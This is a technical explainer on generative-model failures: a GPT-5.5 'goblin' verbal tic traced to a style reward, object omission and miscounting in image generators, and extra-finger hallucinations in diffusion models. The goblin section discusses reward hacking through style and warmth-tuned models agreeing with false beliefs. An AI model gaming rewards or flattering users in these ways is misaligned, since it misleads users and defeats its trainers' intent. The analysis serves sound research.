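The 76.2 percent figure is a share of datasets, so it does not show how large the advantage was. Even a small advantage can make the word common. Suppose one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin and each round of training multiplies the odds of a mention by 1.1. After 50 rounds, about one answer in ten will mention a goblin. The comparison also does not show what raised the reward. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, in which case the word became more common along with the playfulness.

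The third step is plausible because the same weights produce the answers with and without the Nerdy prompt. If training adds 1.1 to the logit of "goblin" wherever a creature metaphor would fit, the word's probability roughly triples in both conditions, for example from 1 to 3 percent with the prompt and from 0.01 to 0.03 percent without it. OpenAI did not report measuring logits, but a change of this kind would produce the pattern it found.

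In the fourth step, OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were part of the same habit, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI's explanation fits these observations well, but the company did not publish the most direct test, which would be to train the same model with and without the reward. A small outside experiment, *goblin mode 24 hours later*, led its author to doubt that reinforcement learning was responsible, because goblins hardly ever appeared when GPT-5.5 answered single questions. But the experiment took only ten answers per question, and a habit that shows up in one answer in 1,000 would be absent from a sample that small 99 percent of the time.

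Rewards often have side effects on style. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of ways models earn rewards without doing what the designers wanted, describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training a small Qwen model with one kind of reward raised its repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58, and some of its stories contained stray strings of symbols. A different reward scheme lowered the score to 7.52, so developers can avoid some of these habits if they notice them in time.

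### Four remedies

OpenAI took four measures, two of which changed prompts and two of which changed training.

| Remedy | What it changed | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | The prompt behind most goblin mentions | The habit in the weights |
| Forbidding creature talk in Codex | The prompt in one product | The habit in the weights, and all other products |
| Removing the reward | The training of later models | Models already trained |
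| Filtering creature words from training data | The training of later models | Models already trained |

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. Mentions rose with GPT-5.5, which had the habit without the personality, so retiring Nerdy was not enough to prevent it.

Removing the reward and filtering the data are changes to training that address the cause of the habit. They probably work best together. If OpenAI had filtered the data but kept the reward, reinforcement learning could have produced the habit again. If it had removed only the reward, the model could have learned the habit from the old examples. Neither measure helped GPT-5.5, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

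### What the Codex instruction achieved

OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI added an instruction to the system prompt. The instruction became public because OpenAI publishes the code of Codex's command-line version. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". According to an Ars Technica report cited by TidBITS, the ban appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words.

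OpenAI gave no figure for how well the ban worked. It published a command that starts Codex with the goblin lines deleted, for users who want to "let the creatures run free". Such a command makes sense only if the habit is still in the model's weights.

The outside experiment tested several models with and without the Codex prompt. One question asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n". GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" in eight of ten answers without the prompt and in none with it, and GPT-5.4's count fell from three to none. Another question asked for a creature starting with "G" and told the model to ignore its system prompt. GPT-5.4 answered "goblin" three times in ten with the Codex prompt and never without it, perhaps because the prompt's ban had supplied the word.

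The Codex prompt also changed answers about goblins in general. When asked whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without the prompt and "good" all ten times with it. Other text in the long prompt, rather than the goblin ban, may have caused the change. A fairer comparison would delete only the goblin lines, as OpenAI's command does.

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026), a pilot study of another verbal habit, counted constructions such as "This is not a course. It is a journey" in Italian texts by language models. This kind of measurement is missing for the goblins.

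| Remedy | Reduction in the construction |
|---|---|
| One-line instruction to avoid it | 48 to 72%, depending on the genre |
| Choosing the best of six drafts | 65% |
| Having a model rewrite the draft | 100% |
| Light fine-tuning on plain examples | 98% |

The samples were small, and the fine-tuning used a different model from the instruction test, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The instruction brought the construction close to the rate in human writing, which was Boggia's goal, while rewriting and fine-tuning at full strength reduced it below that rate. The training method also mattered, since an earlier attempt using pairs of preferred and rejected texts raised the rate from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words.

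### Whether later models lost the habit

The public evidence does not show whether the changes to training worked. TidBITS published its examples on 5 May 2026, under a headline about ChatGPT evading OpenAI's fixes, but they do not show that the changes failed. Those changes came too late for GPT-5.5, and the ban in Codex did not apply to ChatGPT.

GPT-5.6 models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Wu and colleagues reviewed research and user reports up to 1 October and found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in the newest models. The complaints they list about Astra concern dense wording and repeated explanations. This is mildly encouraging, but users may have stopped reporting goblins because the joke had grown old. OpenAI could test whether the habit persists by extending its count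 of the words "goblin" and "gremlin" to the later models, with any instructions against using those words removed.

### Whether a word filter would have served

A program can find the word "goblin" in a finished answer without error, and a new draft usually wouldn't contain it. If 1 percent of answers contained the word, replacing them would require only about 1 percent more drafts. This is much less work than filtering out invented facts.

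As with the filter on names, it is hard to block these words without also blocking legitimate uses, such as goblins in a fantasy story. The list also has to include words the model might use as substitutes. A filter based on OpenAI's first investigation would have blocked "goblin" and "gremlin" but not "raccoon" or "pigeon".

A more flexible method acts during generation. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, built a sampler that watches for listed phrases as the model writes. When one appears, the program goes back to the first token of the phrase, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The new probability, before rescaling, is

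p × 10^(−10s),

where s is a strength between 0 and 1. With s = 0.2, the program divides p by 100. If "goblin" had a probability of 30 percent in an answer about spreadsheets, it would fall to about 0.4 percent. In a story about goblins, where the word might have a probability of 99.9 percent at some point, it would still have about 91 percent. The method can thus spare a word that the text clearly requires, which a simple filter cannot do.

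Banning single tokens is much less precise. If the vocabulary splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" also bans every other word that begins with that token. In Paech and colleagues' tests on Gemma-3-12B, a token ban on 8,000 patterns reduced writing quality to 28 points out of 100. Their sampler removed every listed pattern and slightly improved quality, but going back so often reduced generation speed by 69 to 96 percent. With a list of six creatures, it would go back far less often.

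They also trained the model to prefer other tokens at the points where a listed phrase would begin. This removed 83 to 92 percent of the patterns, kept quality within 1 percent of the original, and did not slow the model down. For a habit that affects every product, changing the weights this way is more practical than running a sampler on each request.

### When suppression is enough

An instruction was a sensible remedy for Codex because OpenAI could add it immediately to a model it had already trained, and any mention of goblins it failed to prevent did little harm. But a developer who uses GPT-5.5 without the Codex prompt would have to notice the habit and write a similar instruction.

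If a company uses an instruction to hide a habit from users but generates training data without that instruction, the next model can also learn the habit. An early ban might have delayed the diagnosis, because the growing number of visible goblins led OpenAI to examine the reward.

A more serious risk is that a reward for style may change more than style. In an experiment described by Wu and colleagues, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. On tasks where mistakes matter, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', and they agreed with false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness. An instruction to use fewer warm phrases might have hidden the change in tone without fixing the errors. The models' scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the problem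 either.

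## Images that leave out or miscount what was asked for

Image generators often leave out something the prompt asks for. *Correcting Diffusion Generation through Resampling* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cat on a chair looking across a table at a glass. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, sometimes leaves out the glass. Generators also draw the wrong number of objects, give one object's colour to another, put objects in the wrong place and include things the prompt ruled out.

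### How often images depart from the prompt

*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) divides image errors into 27 types, with 25 to 30 difficult prompts for each. People judged the images that five open models produced. The table shows the percentage of correct images for three of the models, of which SDXL is the oldest.

| What the prompt tests | FLUX | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
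| Colours on the right objects | 93 | 97 | 40 |
| Shapes on the right objects | 60 | 50 | 3 |
| Positions of objects | 50 | 23 | 10 |
| Leaving out what the prompt excludes | 25 | 46 | 46 |
| The reverse of a normal relation | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Exact numbers of objects | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The newer models mostly put colours on the right objects, but they were no better than SDXL at leaving things out. All five models failed every counting prompt, such as a request for exactly two red apples and three yellow bananas on a plate. With so few prompts, the true success rate could be as high as 10 percent. In another counting test, FLUX succeeded on 65.5 percent of prompts for one object, 10.3 percent for two and 3.4 percent for three. It failed about a third of the time even with a single object, so the prompts or the grading must have been demanding.

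Simpler prompts give much better results. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for Qwen-Image, an open model from 2025. On GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts, the model succeeded on 92 percent of prompts for two objects, 89 percent of counting prompts and 76 percent of position prompts. On a second benchmark, with dense descriptions of spatial scenes, it got objects right 87 percent of the time, but only 24 percent for comparisons between objects and 38 percent for scenes where one object partly hides another.

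In *ImagenWorld* (2026), Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues had people rate 14 models on practical tasks such as making posters, charts and screenshots. For images made from text alone, the average score for following the prompt ranged from 0.55 out of 1 for SDXL to 0.90 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. The models often skipped parts of complex instructions, and some drew pie charts whose percentages did not add up to 100. The scores do not measure what share of images had something missing, because an image that lacks one item out of ten can still get a high rating. All the models tested came out in 2025 or earlier, so the leading image generators of late 2026 may do better.

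### How words compete for parts of the picture

Many image generators connect the prompt to the picture through cross-attention. At each denoising step, the network computes a list of numbers qᵢ for each position i on the canvas and a list kⱼ for each token j in the prompt. It compares every position with every token and applies softmax to get the share of position i's attention that goes to token j:

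Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d).

Here d is the length of the lists, and the sum runs over every token m. Each token j also has a value vⱼ, which carries its content, and position i receives the sum of the values, each weighted by its share. The shares that one word gets across the canvas form its attention map, which shows where the word affects the picture.

The attention shares at each position add up to 1, so words compete for attention there. Suppose the prompt is "a woman writing with a dart", and at the position of the object in her hand, "writing" scores 3 before softmax and "dart" scores 1. Ignoring the other words, "writing" gets 88 percent of the attention and "dart" gets 12 percent. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a real model. Both words attended to the hand and the tool, but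 "writing" dominated, and the model drew a pen instead of a dart. Two objects in a prompt can compete for a region in the same way, and the one with less attention may be missing from the image.

Words also bring in things that are not in the prompt. In Huberman and colleagues' attention maps, "howling" affected the moon as well as the wolf's mouth, and "dragon" affected flames in a picture whose prompt did not include fire. These associations come from training pictures and usually help, but they can override an unusual request. For example, a prompt for a butterfly in a beehive often produced a butterfly on a flower.

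Such errors are hard to reverse because the overall scene forms before the details. When Huberman and colleagues asked for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, the first steps produced a night scene with a moon. Later steps could change details such as fur, but not the time of day.

Exact numbers are probably harder than colours because an attention map has no separate entry for each object. The map can show that "banana" affects a patch of the image, but that patch may become two bananas or four as the details form. Excluding an object is hard for a different reason, which is that the word "trees" in "no trees" can make the model add trees.

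FLUX and other newer models process words and image positions together in the same attention layers. The words still compete with each other for attention at each position, and now also with other parts of the picture.

### Why stronger guidance is not enough

Guidance is the standard way to make a picture follow its prompt more closely. It exaggerates the difference between the noise estimates with and without the prompt. Suppose one number in the estimate is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. A guidance strength of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, far above both estimates. High guidance strengths reduce variety and cause harsh contrast and oversaturated colours. Guidance also requires two estimates per step, which roughly doubles the computation, unless developers have trained the model to imitate the guided result directly.

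Guidance strengthens the effect of the whole prompt, including any wrong association. If the prompt about the dart leads the network to draw a pen, a higher w may only produce a clearer pen.

A negative prompt gives the user more control by describing what the picture should not contain. For a park without trees, the negative prompt would be "trees". In the guidance formula, the estimate for the negative prompt replaces the estimate without a prompt, so the formula pushes the picture away from the unwanted content. *VSF* (Guo and Du, 2026) describes a version for fast models that finish a picture in one to eight steps. This version flips the sign of the attention values from the negative prompt, so these words subtract their content from the picture instead of adding it.

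Negative prompts help less when a picture fails because of a learned association. In one method, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, chooses the negative prompts while the picture forms. On 100 hard prompts in Huberman and colleagues' tests, this method scored 56.3 out of 100, compared with 55.7 for Stable Diffusion 3 alone.

### Rewriting the prompt

Rewriting works best when it addresses the specific error. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *One Rewrite to Fix Them All*, present a method called TARA that has five steps:

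1. The generator makes a picture from the original prompt.
2. A vision-language model checks each requirement in the prompt separately, such as whether there is a car and whether it is orange.
3. The program chooses an instruction for each type of failure. For a wrong count, it gives the number as both a word and a digit and asks for clearly separate objects. For a missing object, it asks for the object to be prominent in the foreground.
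4. A language model combines these instructions into one short prompt, and the generator makes a second picture.
5. The program keeps the second picture only if it meets more of the requirements than the first.

On one benchmark, four generators met an average of 68 percent of the requirements with the original prompts and 76.4 percent with TARA. They averaged 70.8 percent with VisualPrompter, which rewrites the prompt the same way for every type of error. On the benchmark's counting prompts, FLUX rose from 67.7 to 77.6 percent with TARA. TARA took 16 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 13.7 seconds for a single picture from the original prompt.

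The last step, a filter, accounts for part of the gain. Removing it lowered the score by 3.6 points, about as much as removing the type-specific instructions (3.8 points). The program kept the second picture in only 22.5 to 29.7 percent of cases, depending on the type of error. A fairer baseline would have been to draw a second picture from the original prompt and keep the better of the two.

The filter also used the same vision-language model that graded the results, which favours TARA. When four other models graded the pictures, TARA's average lead over VisualPrompter shrank from 4.1 points to between 2.4 and 3.2. Human raters still judged that TARA's pictures followed the prompt better than the originals in 58 to 62 percent of cases and worse in 18 to 20 percent.

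Poor prompt rewriting can make results worse. BeautifulPrompt, which adds words meant to make pictures more attractive, lowered FLUX's score on the same benchmark from 74.5 to 44.9 percent.

FaithRewriter, a method by Liu, Ji and colleagues, trains a small language model to rewrite image prompts. To produce the training data, a larger process runs first: a language model expands a prompt, and the program generates a picture from it. If the picture shows an error, a vision-language model corrects the wording, and the program generates another picture to check the correction. The small model learns from thousands of pairs of faulty and corrected wording to favor the corrected version. It can then rewrite new prompts without generating test pictures.

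This raised Qwen-Image's score on the benchmark of spatial scenes from 63.1 to 70.8 percent, compared with 66.2 percent for a rewriter trained on text alone. The score for scenes with partly hidden objects rose from 38 to 53 percent. GenEval's simpler prompts left less room for improvement. The overall score there rose from 87 to 89 percent, and the counting score from 89 to 93 percent.

### Changing the prompt between steps

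Huberman and colleagues use different prompts at different stages of the same picture. A language model looks for a conflict between the request and common associations, and replaces the difficult object with one that has a similar shape and position. For a lion doing a handstand, the generator uses these prompts:

| Denoising steps | Prompt |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | A man doing a handstand in the park |
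| 5–6 | A man in a lion costume doing a handstand in the park |
| 7–50 | A lion doing a handstand in the park |

Stage-aware prompting changes only the prompt's text, and does so while the image forms. The early steps set the pose using a man, whom the model can easily draw in that pose, and the later steps turn the man into a lion. A user cannot do this by rewording a single prompt, so the method is also a generation-time intervention.

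GPT-4o graded the pictures on a five-point scale, which Huberman and colleagues converted to scores from 20 to 100. Whoops has 500 prompts that defy common sense, 100 of which make up the hard set. ContraBench has 40 prompts that conflict with common associations.

| Generator and method | Whoops | Hard set | ContraBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 78.9 | 44.3 | 57.2 |
| FLUX, staged prompts | 85.1 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
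| Stable Diffusion 3 | 82.6 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, staged prompts | 85.9 | 64.4 | 65.3 |

GPT-4o also wrote the staged prompts, so its grades might favour the method. But when 61 people compared the staged pictures with those from five other methods, they judged that the staged pictures followed the prompt better 70 to 81 percent of the time. The method needs one call to a language model per prompt and hardly affected scores on ordinary prompts. The tests did not compare it with generating several pictures from the plain prompt and choosing the best.

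A score of 62 is about 3 on the original scale, meaning the main subjects are present but something important is missing or wrong. Huberman and colleagues sort the remaining failures by cause in their supplementary material. In 63.3 percent of them, the language model chose an unsuitable substitute, and in 3.3 percent, it switched prompts at the wrong step. Many of the unsuitable substitutes were easy to correct by hand, such as the one for a picture of a man welding without a mask.

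The other 33.3 percent of failures persisted even with suitable prompts. The generator could not draw a man jumping into an empty swimming pool, or a compass marked north, south, south and west. The method also could not produce specific quantities or precise orientations that were difficult for the generator. These percentages may come from as few as 30 failures, so they are only rough estimates of how common each cause is.

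### Adjusting the canvas so that no object is neglected

Attend-and-Excite, which Chefer and colleagues introduced in 2023, acts on the competition between words. It looks at the attention map of each object named in the prompt and finds the map's highest value. If the highest value for an object is low, no part of the canvas is strongly linked to it, and the object will probably be missing. The method measures the problem with the loss

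L = max over objects s of (1 − max over positions i of Aᵢₛ).

For a prompt about a cat and a turtle, suppose the highest attention value is 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "turtle". The two terms are 0.2 and 0.8, so the loss is 0.8 and depends only on the turtle, the most neglected object. The program then changes the noisy canvas z slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

new z = z − α∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the canvas and α sets the size of the change. Denoising then continues from the new canvas. The program makes these changes in the first half of the steps, while the layout is still forming. The weights stay the same, but computing the gradient requires extra passes through the network.

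The loss depends only on the highest attention value for each word, so one clearly drawn cat can satisfy it even if the prompt asks for three. The method can therefore help with missing objects but cannot directly correct a count. High attention also does not guarantee that a recognisable object will appear.

### Choosing among several pictures

A number called the seed determines the starting noise, which strongly affects which objects appear. Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, asked two older versions of Stable Diffusion for pictures with four objects. Version 1.4 drew all four in 27 percent of pictures and version 2 in 31 percent. With 11 seeds per prompt, 80 percent of the prompts produced at least one complete picture.

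A filter that recognised complete pictures without error could have raised the success rate from about 30 to 80 percent by choosing among 11 attempts per prompt, without changing the prompt or the generator. If every prompt had been equally difficult, at least one of the 11 attempts would have succeeded for about 97 percent of prompts. The difference between 80 and 97 percent means that some prompts almost never work.

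Real filters also make mistakes. An automatic judge built by Hayes and colleagues matched human judgments on 67.4 percent of pictures, though it came close to human accuracy on counts. Part of its method was to ask a vision-language model questions such as how many dogs a picture contains, without giving it the prompt. Models given the prompt were more likely to report that the picture matched it.

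Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared choosing among finished pictures with several methods that change how pictures are generated. They generated 5, 10 or 15 pictures per caption and used an object detector to choose the one most likely to contain every requested object. In their automatic tests, the pictures chosen this way contained more of the requested objects than those made with Attend-and-Excite, one of the methods that change generation. Attend-and-Excite also needed about as much computation as the selection methods, or more, so it had no clear advantage.

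They then applied the detector during generation with particle filtering, a form of sequential Monte Carlo, which also works for structured text. The particles are noisy pictures. At intervals, the program predicts what each finished picture will look like, runs the detector on the prediction and resamples the pictures according to the result.

If the detector gives a requested object a probability D of being present, the object contributes the factor

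D / (D + (1 − D)m)

to the picture's weight. Here m estimates how likely it is that the prompt asked for the object even though the picture lacks it. The worse the generator is at drawing an object, the higher m is. With m = 0.23, a picture with D = 0.9 gets a factor of 0.98 and one with D = 0.1 gets 0.33, so the first is three times as likely to survive. At later checks, the program divides by the previous weight so that it does not count the same evidence twice. Another factor, from a network trained to tell real pictures from generated ones, favours realistic pictures.

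Human annotators listed the objects they saw in pictures generated from two sets of captions. The table gives the percentage of requested objects that were present.

| Method | Captions written by GPT | Captions of real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary picture | 64.5 | 59.9 |
| Choosing with an object detector | 71.0 | 67.4 |
| Particle filtering | 75.8 | 68.1 |

To separate the effect of resampling from that of the scoring rule, Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tested the full rule as a filter that only chose among finished pictures. In automatic tests, resampling during generation raised the share of requested objects present from 67.2 to 73 percent on the first set and from 80.5 to 83.8 percent on the second. This is good evidence that acting during generation can achieve more than a filter that uses the same information, but the advantage was modest and the generator, Stable Diffusion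 2.1, is now old.

### Stopping a failed picture early

Filtering finished pictures wastes computation on the ones that are rejected. Betti and colleagues reduce this waste with HEaD+, which checks each picture partway through generation. It first predicts the final picture from the noisy intermediate one. A small network then uses this prediction, the attention maps and each object's name to estimate whether that object will appear. If an object is likely to be missing, HEaD+ stops and starts again with another seed. An optional part of the network predicts the objects' positions, so HEaD+ can also check relations such as left and right.

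The time saved depends on how early the check comes. If 27 percent of pictures are complete, a system needs to generate 3.7 full pictures on average to get a complete one. A perfect check halfway through would halve the time spent on the 2.7 failures, reducing the total to the time needed for 2.35 full pictures, a saving of about 37 percent. Betti and colleagues report savings of up to 32 percent, and their method raised the probability of a complete four-object picture by 7.85 percent with Stable Diffusion 1.4. An earlier version, from *Optimizing Resource Consumption in Diffusion Models through Hallucination Early Detection* (2024), saved only 11.55 percent on these more complex prompts.

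In *Early Estimation of Language to Latent Alignment in Diffusion Models*, Ramos, Cohen and colleagues (2025) retrained CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to choose the best of several unfinished pictures. Generating six pictures at 50 steps each takes 300 steps. Keeping only the best one after 20 steps cuts the total to 6 × 20 + 30 = 150. The final picture's score for matching the prompt was about 2 percent lower than when ordinary CLIP chose among six finished pictures. At step 20, ordinary CLIP did no better than a random choice. The retrained version also worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, although its training pictures came only from SDXL.

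Both methods run during generation, but they only reduce the computation needed to search through seeds, because they do not change how the model generates the images that are kept.

### What better training has changed

Better generators have made some of these repairs less necessary. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used CLIP's small text encoder, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX add a much larger one from a language model. Developers also now train many generators on model-written captions, which describe more of each picture than ordinary web captions do. Comparisons between old and new generators do not show how much each change helped, because the models also differ in size, design and training data.

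Attend-and-Excite is mainly for prompts with a few objects, and generators such as Qwen-Image already handle most of these from the prompt alone. Colours are also less of a problem, since four of the five models tested by Hayes and colleagues put them on the right objects more than 90 percent of the time.

Training can also strengthen the link between words and image regions directly. TokenCompose does this by fine-tuning the generator so that each object's attention map matches the object's outline in the training pictures. When Betti and colleagues applied HEaD+ to TokenCompose, the probability of a picture containing all four requested objects still rose by 6.52 percent, so in this case checking during generation helped even after better training.

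Generators from 2025 still need the most improvement with exact numbers of objects in complex scenes, requests to leave something out, and arrangements that contradict what the model has learned. Staged prompts help with many unusual arrangements, and generating several images helps when some seeds succeed. If a generator cannot draw an empty swimming pool even with a suitable prompt, it probably needs new training, or the user needs a tool to edit the finished image.

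## Hands with extra fingers and other impossible shapes

A picture can include everything in the prompt and still show something impossible, such as a hand with six fingers. Diffusion researchers call such a picture a hallucination if it is unlike anything the training data allows. A model can produce one without a prompt or any faulty training pictures. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background, and some of the hands it generated had six to eight fingers.

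Hands in ordinary photographs are often small or partly hidden. This is a common explanation for malformed hands and may contribute to the problem in large generators, but it cannot explain the extra fingers in this experiment.

### Samples that stop between clusters

Reversing the sign of the network's noise estimate at a denoising step and dividing by the noise's standard deviation gives the score, which is the direction in which the data become more probable most quickly. For a single number x with probability density p(x), the score is the slope of the density's logarithm:

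s(x) = d/dx log p(x).

Aithal and colleagues studied the score using training data made of single numbers in three tight clusters around 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Near a cluster with centre μ, the true score of the clean data is (μ − x)/0.05², which pushes a sample towards the centre. Halfway between two clusters, the score changes direction abruptly. It is about −189 at 1.49, pushing the sample down towards 1, and about +189 at 1.51, pushing it up towards 2.

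A neural network learns a smoother curve. Suppose this curve is correct at 1.3 (−120) and 1.7 (+120) but straight in between. The score at 1.51 is then only 6, which may be too weak to move the sample to a cluster before denoising ends, so the sample stays in the gap, where there are no training data. Aithal and colleagues named this effect mode interpolation, because statisticians call the peaks of a distribution modes.

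The researchers trained a model on 50,000 of these numbers, and a small share of the 100 million numbers it generated fell into the gaps. The share was smaller with more training data, more denoising steps or wider gaps. With 25 clusters on a square grid, samples landed between neighbouring clusters but not along the diagonals. When they replaced the network's score with the true score, no samples landed in the gaps, which is strong evidence that the network's errors caused the problem in their tests.

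### From numbers to shapes and fingers

The next experiment used small black-and-white training pictures with three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each shape appeared in half of the pictures and only in its own column, so no training picture contained two of the same shape. About 5 percent of the generated pictures contained a repeated shape.

Aithal and colleagues found the interpolation in the network's activations, where pictures with two squares lay between a group with a square near the top and a group with a square near the bottom. The model had not averaged the pixels of two pictures, which would have produced two faint squares.

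An extra finger could arise in the same way if the network draws one finger in two possible positions. Aithal and colleagues did not map the activations for hands, so this analogy is plausible but undemonstrated. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) found a link between errors in the score and malformed hands, but those errors accounted for only 44 percent of the variation in how often such hands appeared.

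### Detecting a bad sample from its history

At every step, a program can use the network's noise estimate to predict the finished sample. For ordinary samples in the number experiments, this prediction hardly changed over the last 20 steps. For samples that ended in a gap, it kept moving. Aithal and colleagues measured this with the variance

V = (1/n) Σ (x̂ₜ − m)²,

where x̂ₜ is the prediction at step t, m is the average of the predictions, and n is the number of steps in the chosen period. If four successive predictions are 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00, V is 0.00005. If they are 1.2, 1.7, 1.4 and 1.6, V is about 0.037, more than 700 times as high. The detector rejects a sample if V is above a threshold.

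| Data | Bad samples removed | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Single numbers | 95% | 98% |
| Points on a grid | 96% | 95% |
| Simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The abstract reports removing over 95 percent of hallucinations while keeping 96 percent of good samples. These figures match the averages of the first three rows, which all use synthetic data. The paper also claims a sensitivity (the share of bad samples caught) and a specificity (the share of good samples kept) above 0.92, without naming the data. The results on synthetic data support this claim, but the results on hands fall short of it.

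The hand test used 88 good and 40 bad pictures. At the reported rates, the detector would keep about 71 good hands and 8 bad ones, so a tenth of the hands it kept would still be wrong. For shapes, where only 5 percent of pictures are bad before filtering, the share of bad pictures would fall to about 0.3 percent.

This detector is an output filter, but unlike filters that examine only the finished picture, it needs a record of the predictions the model made during generation. Someone without that record can add noise back to the finished picture and run the model on the noisy versions. This still requires the model, so a person who has only a picture from a closed service cannot use the detector.

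For shapes, the predictions varied most between steps 850 and 700 of 1,000, before the final steps. A program could therefore stop some bad pictures early, as HEaD+ does for missing objects. But the right steps to check depend on the data and the sampler, so an operator would need labelled examples to find them.

### Why random noise can free a trapped sample

Two common samplers can produce different numbers of bad samples from the same trained network. DDPM (Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Model) adds a little fresh noise after each denoising step. DDIM (Denoising Diffusion Implicit Model) adds none, so the starting noise determines the picture. DDIM can also skip most of the steps, which makes it much faster.

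*Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (Ashiq, Arora and colleagues, 2026) analyses both samplers on data made of well-separated clusters. It proves that a DDIM sample first moves quickly towards the line between the two nearest clusters and then moves along it. The score pushes the sample away from the line's midpoint, but the push is very weak close to the midpoint and zero exactly there.

Suppose two clusters are 1 unit apart, nine steps remain, and a sample's distance from the midpoint doubles at every step. A sample that starts 0.0005 from the midpoint ends 0.256 away, about halfway to the nearest cluster. If random noise first moves it 0.01 from the midpoint, six doublings are enough to bring it to the cluster. Noise can also push a sample back, but the sample stays near the midpoint only if the random pushes cancel out until the end. Ashiq and colleagues proved that this is very unlikely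 under their assumptions.

The main experiment used 100,000 samples drawn from data with 25 clusters. DDIM left more samples in the gaps between clusters than DDPM did, and using more DDIM steps did not remove the difference. Adding a few DDPM steps at the end helped some trapped samples escape.

Ashiq and colleagues proved their result for the exact score and present it as a challenge to the view that smoothing alone causes mode interpolation. The dispute is smaller than it looks because, as they also note, both samplers have the same distribution of samples at each noise level when the score is exact. Almost no samples would then end in a gap with either sampler, which agrees with the earlier test that used the true score. The proof explains why a sample near the midpoint gets stuck, but not why so many samples get there. The network's errors probably explain that, and the random noise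 in DDPM helps to correct them.

### Counting the fingers

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, tested the samplers on real hands. They trained a model on 5,050 photographs, each showing exactly five fingers. One program rejected generated hands that were too blurred or deformed to count, and another counted the fingers on the rest. The last column of the table is calculated from the previous two.

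| Sampler | Steps | Uncountable | Wrong count | Wrong count among countable hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 25 | 18.1% | 13.0% | 15.8% |
| DDIM | 50 | 12.5% | 13.9% | 15.8% |
| DDIM | 100 | 10.6% | 14.6% | 16.3% |
| DDPM | 1,000 | 2.4% | 10.8% | 11.0% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that more DDIM steps make finger counts worse. Much of the increase in wrong counts occurs because more hands become clear enough to count. The error rate among countable hands hardly changes, so extra steps make hands clearer without correcting the number of fingers. DDPM did better on both measures, but it used at least ten times as many steps.

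On pictures of simple shapes, by contrast, extra DDIM steps reduced wrong counts from 3.5 to 2.3 percent, and DDPM reduced them to 0.6 percent. A fix that works on simple shapes may therefore not help much with hands.

Filtering DDIM's output would take far less computation than switching to DDPM. With 25 DDIM steps, 69 percent of hands were acceptable, so producing each good hand would take about 36 steps with a perfect filter. With DDPM and the same filter, it would take about 1,150. The two programs were 96 and 99 percent accurate in a check of 500 pictures. If a filter combining them were right 96 percent of the time for both good and bad hands, about 98 percent of the hands it released would be good.

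The counting program counts only fingertips, so it accepts a hand with five middle fingers and no thumb. FID, a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones, cannot replace counting, because in these tests it closely tracked the share of hands whose fingers could not be counted but not the share with the wrong number of fingers.

### Sharpening the score during sampling

Another approach corrects the smoothed score while the model draws. Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, use

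sharpened score = s(x) − αs″(x),

where s″ is the second derivative, which measures how strongly the score curves, and α sets the strength of the correction. The program estimates s″ by running the network on two slightly altered samples, x + δ and x − δ. With the settings for single numbers (δ = 0.1 and α = 0.01), the formula becomes

3s(x) − s(x + δ) − s(x − δ).

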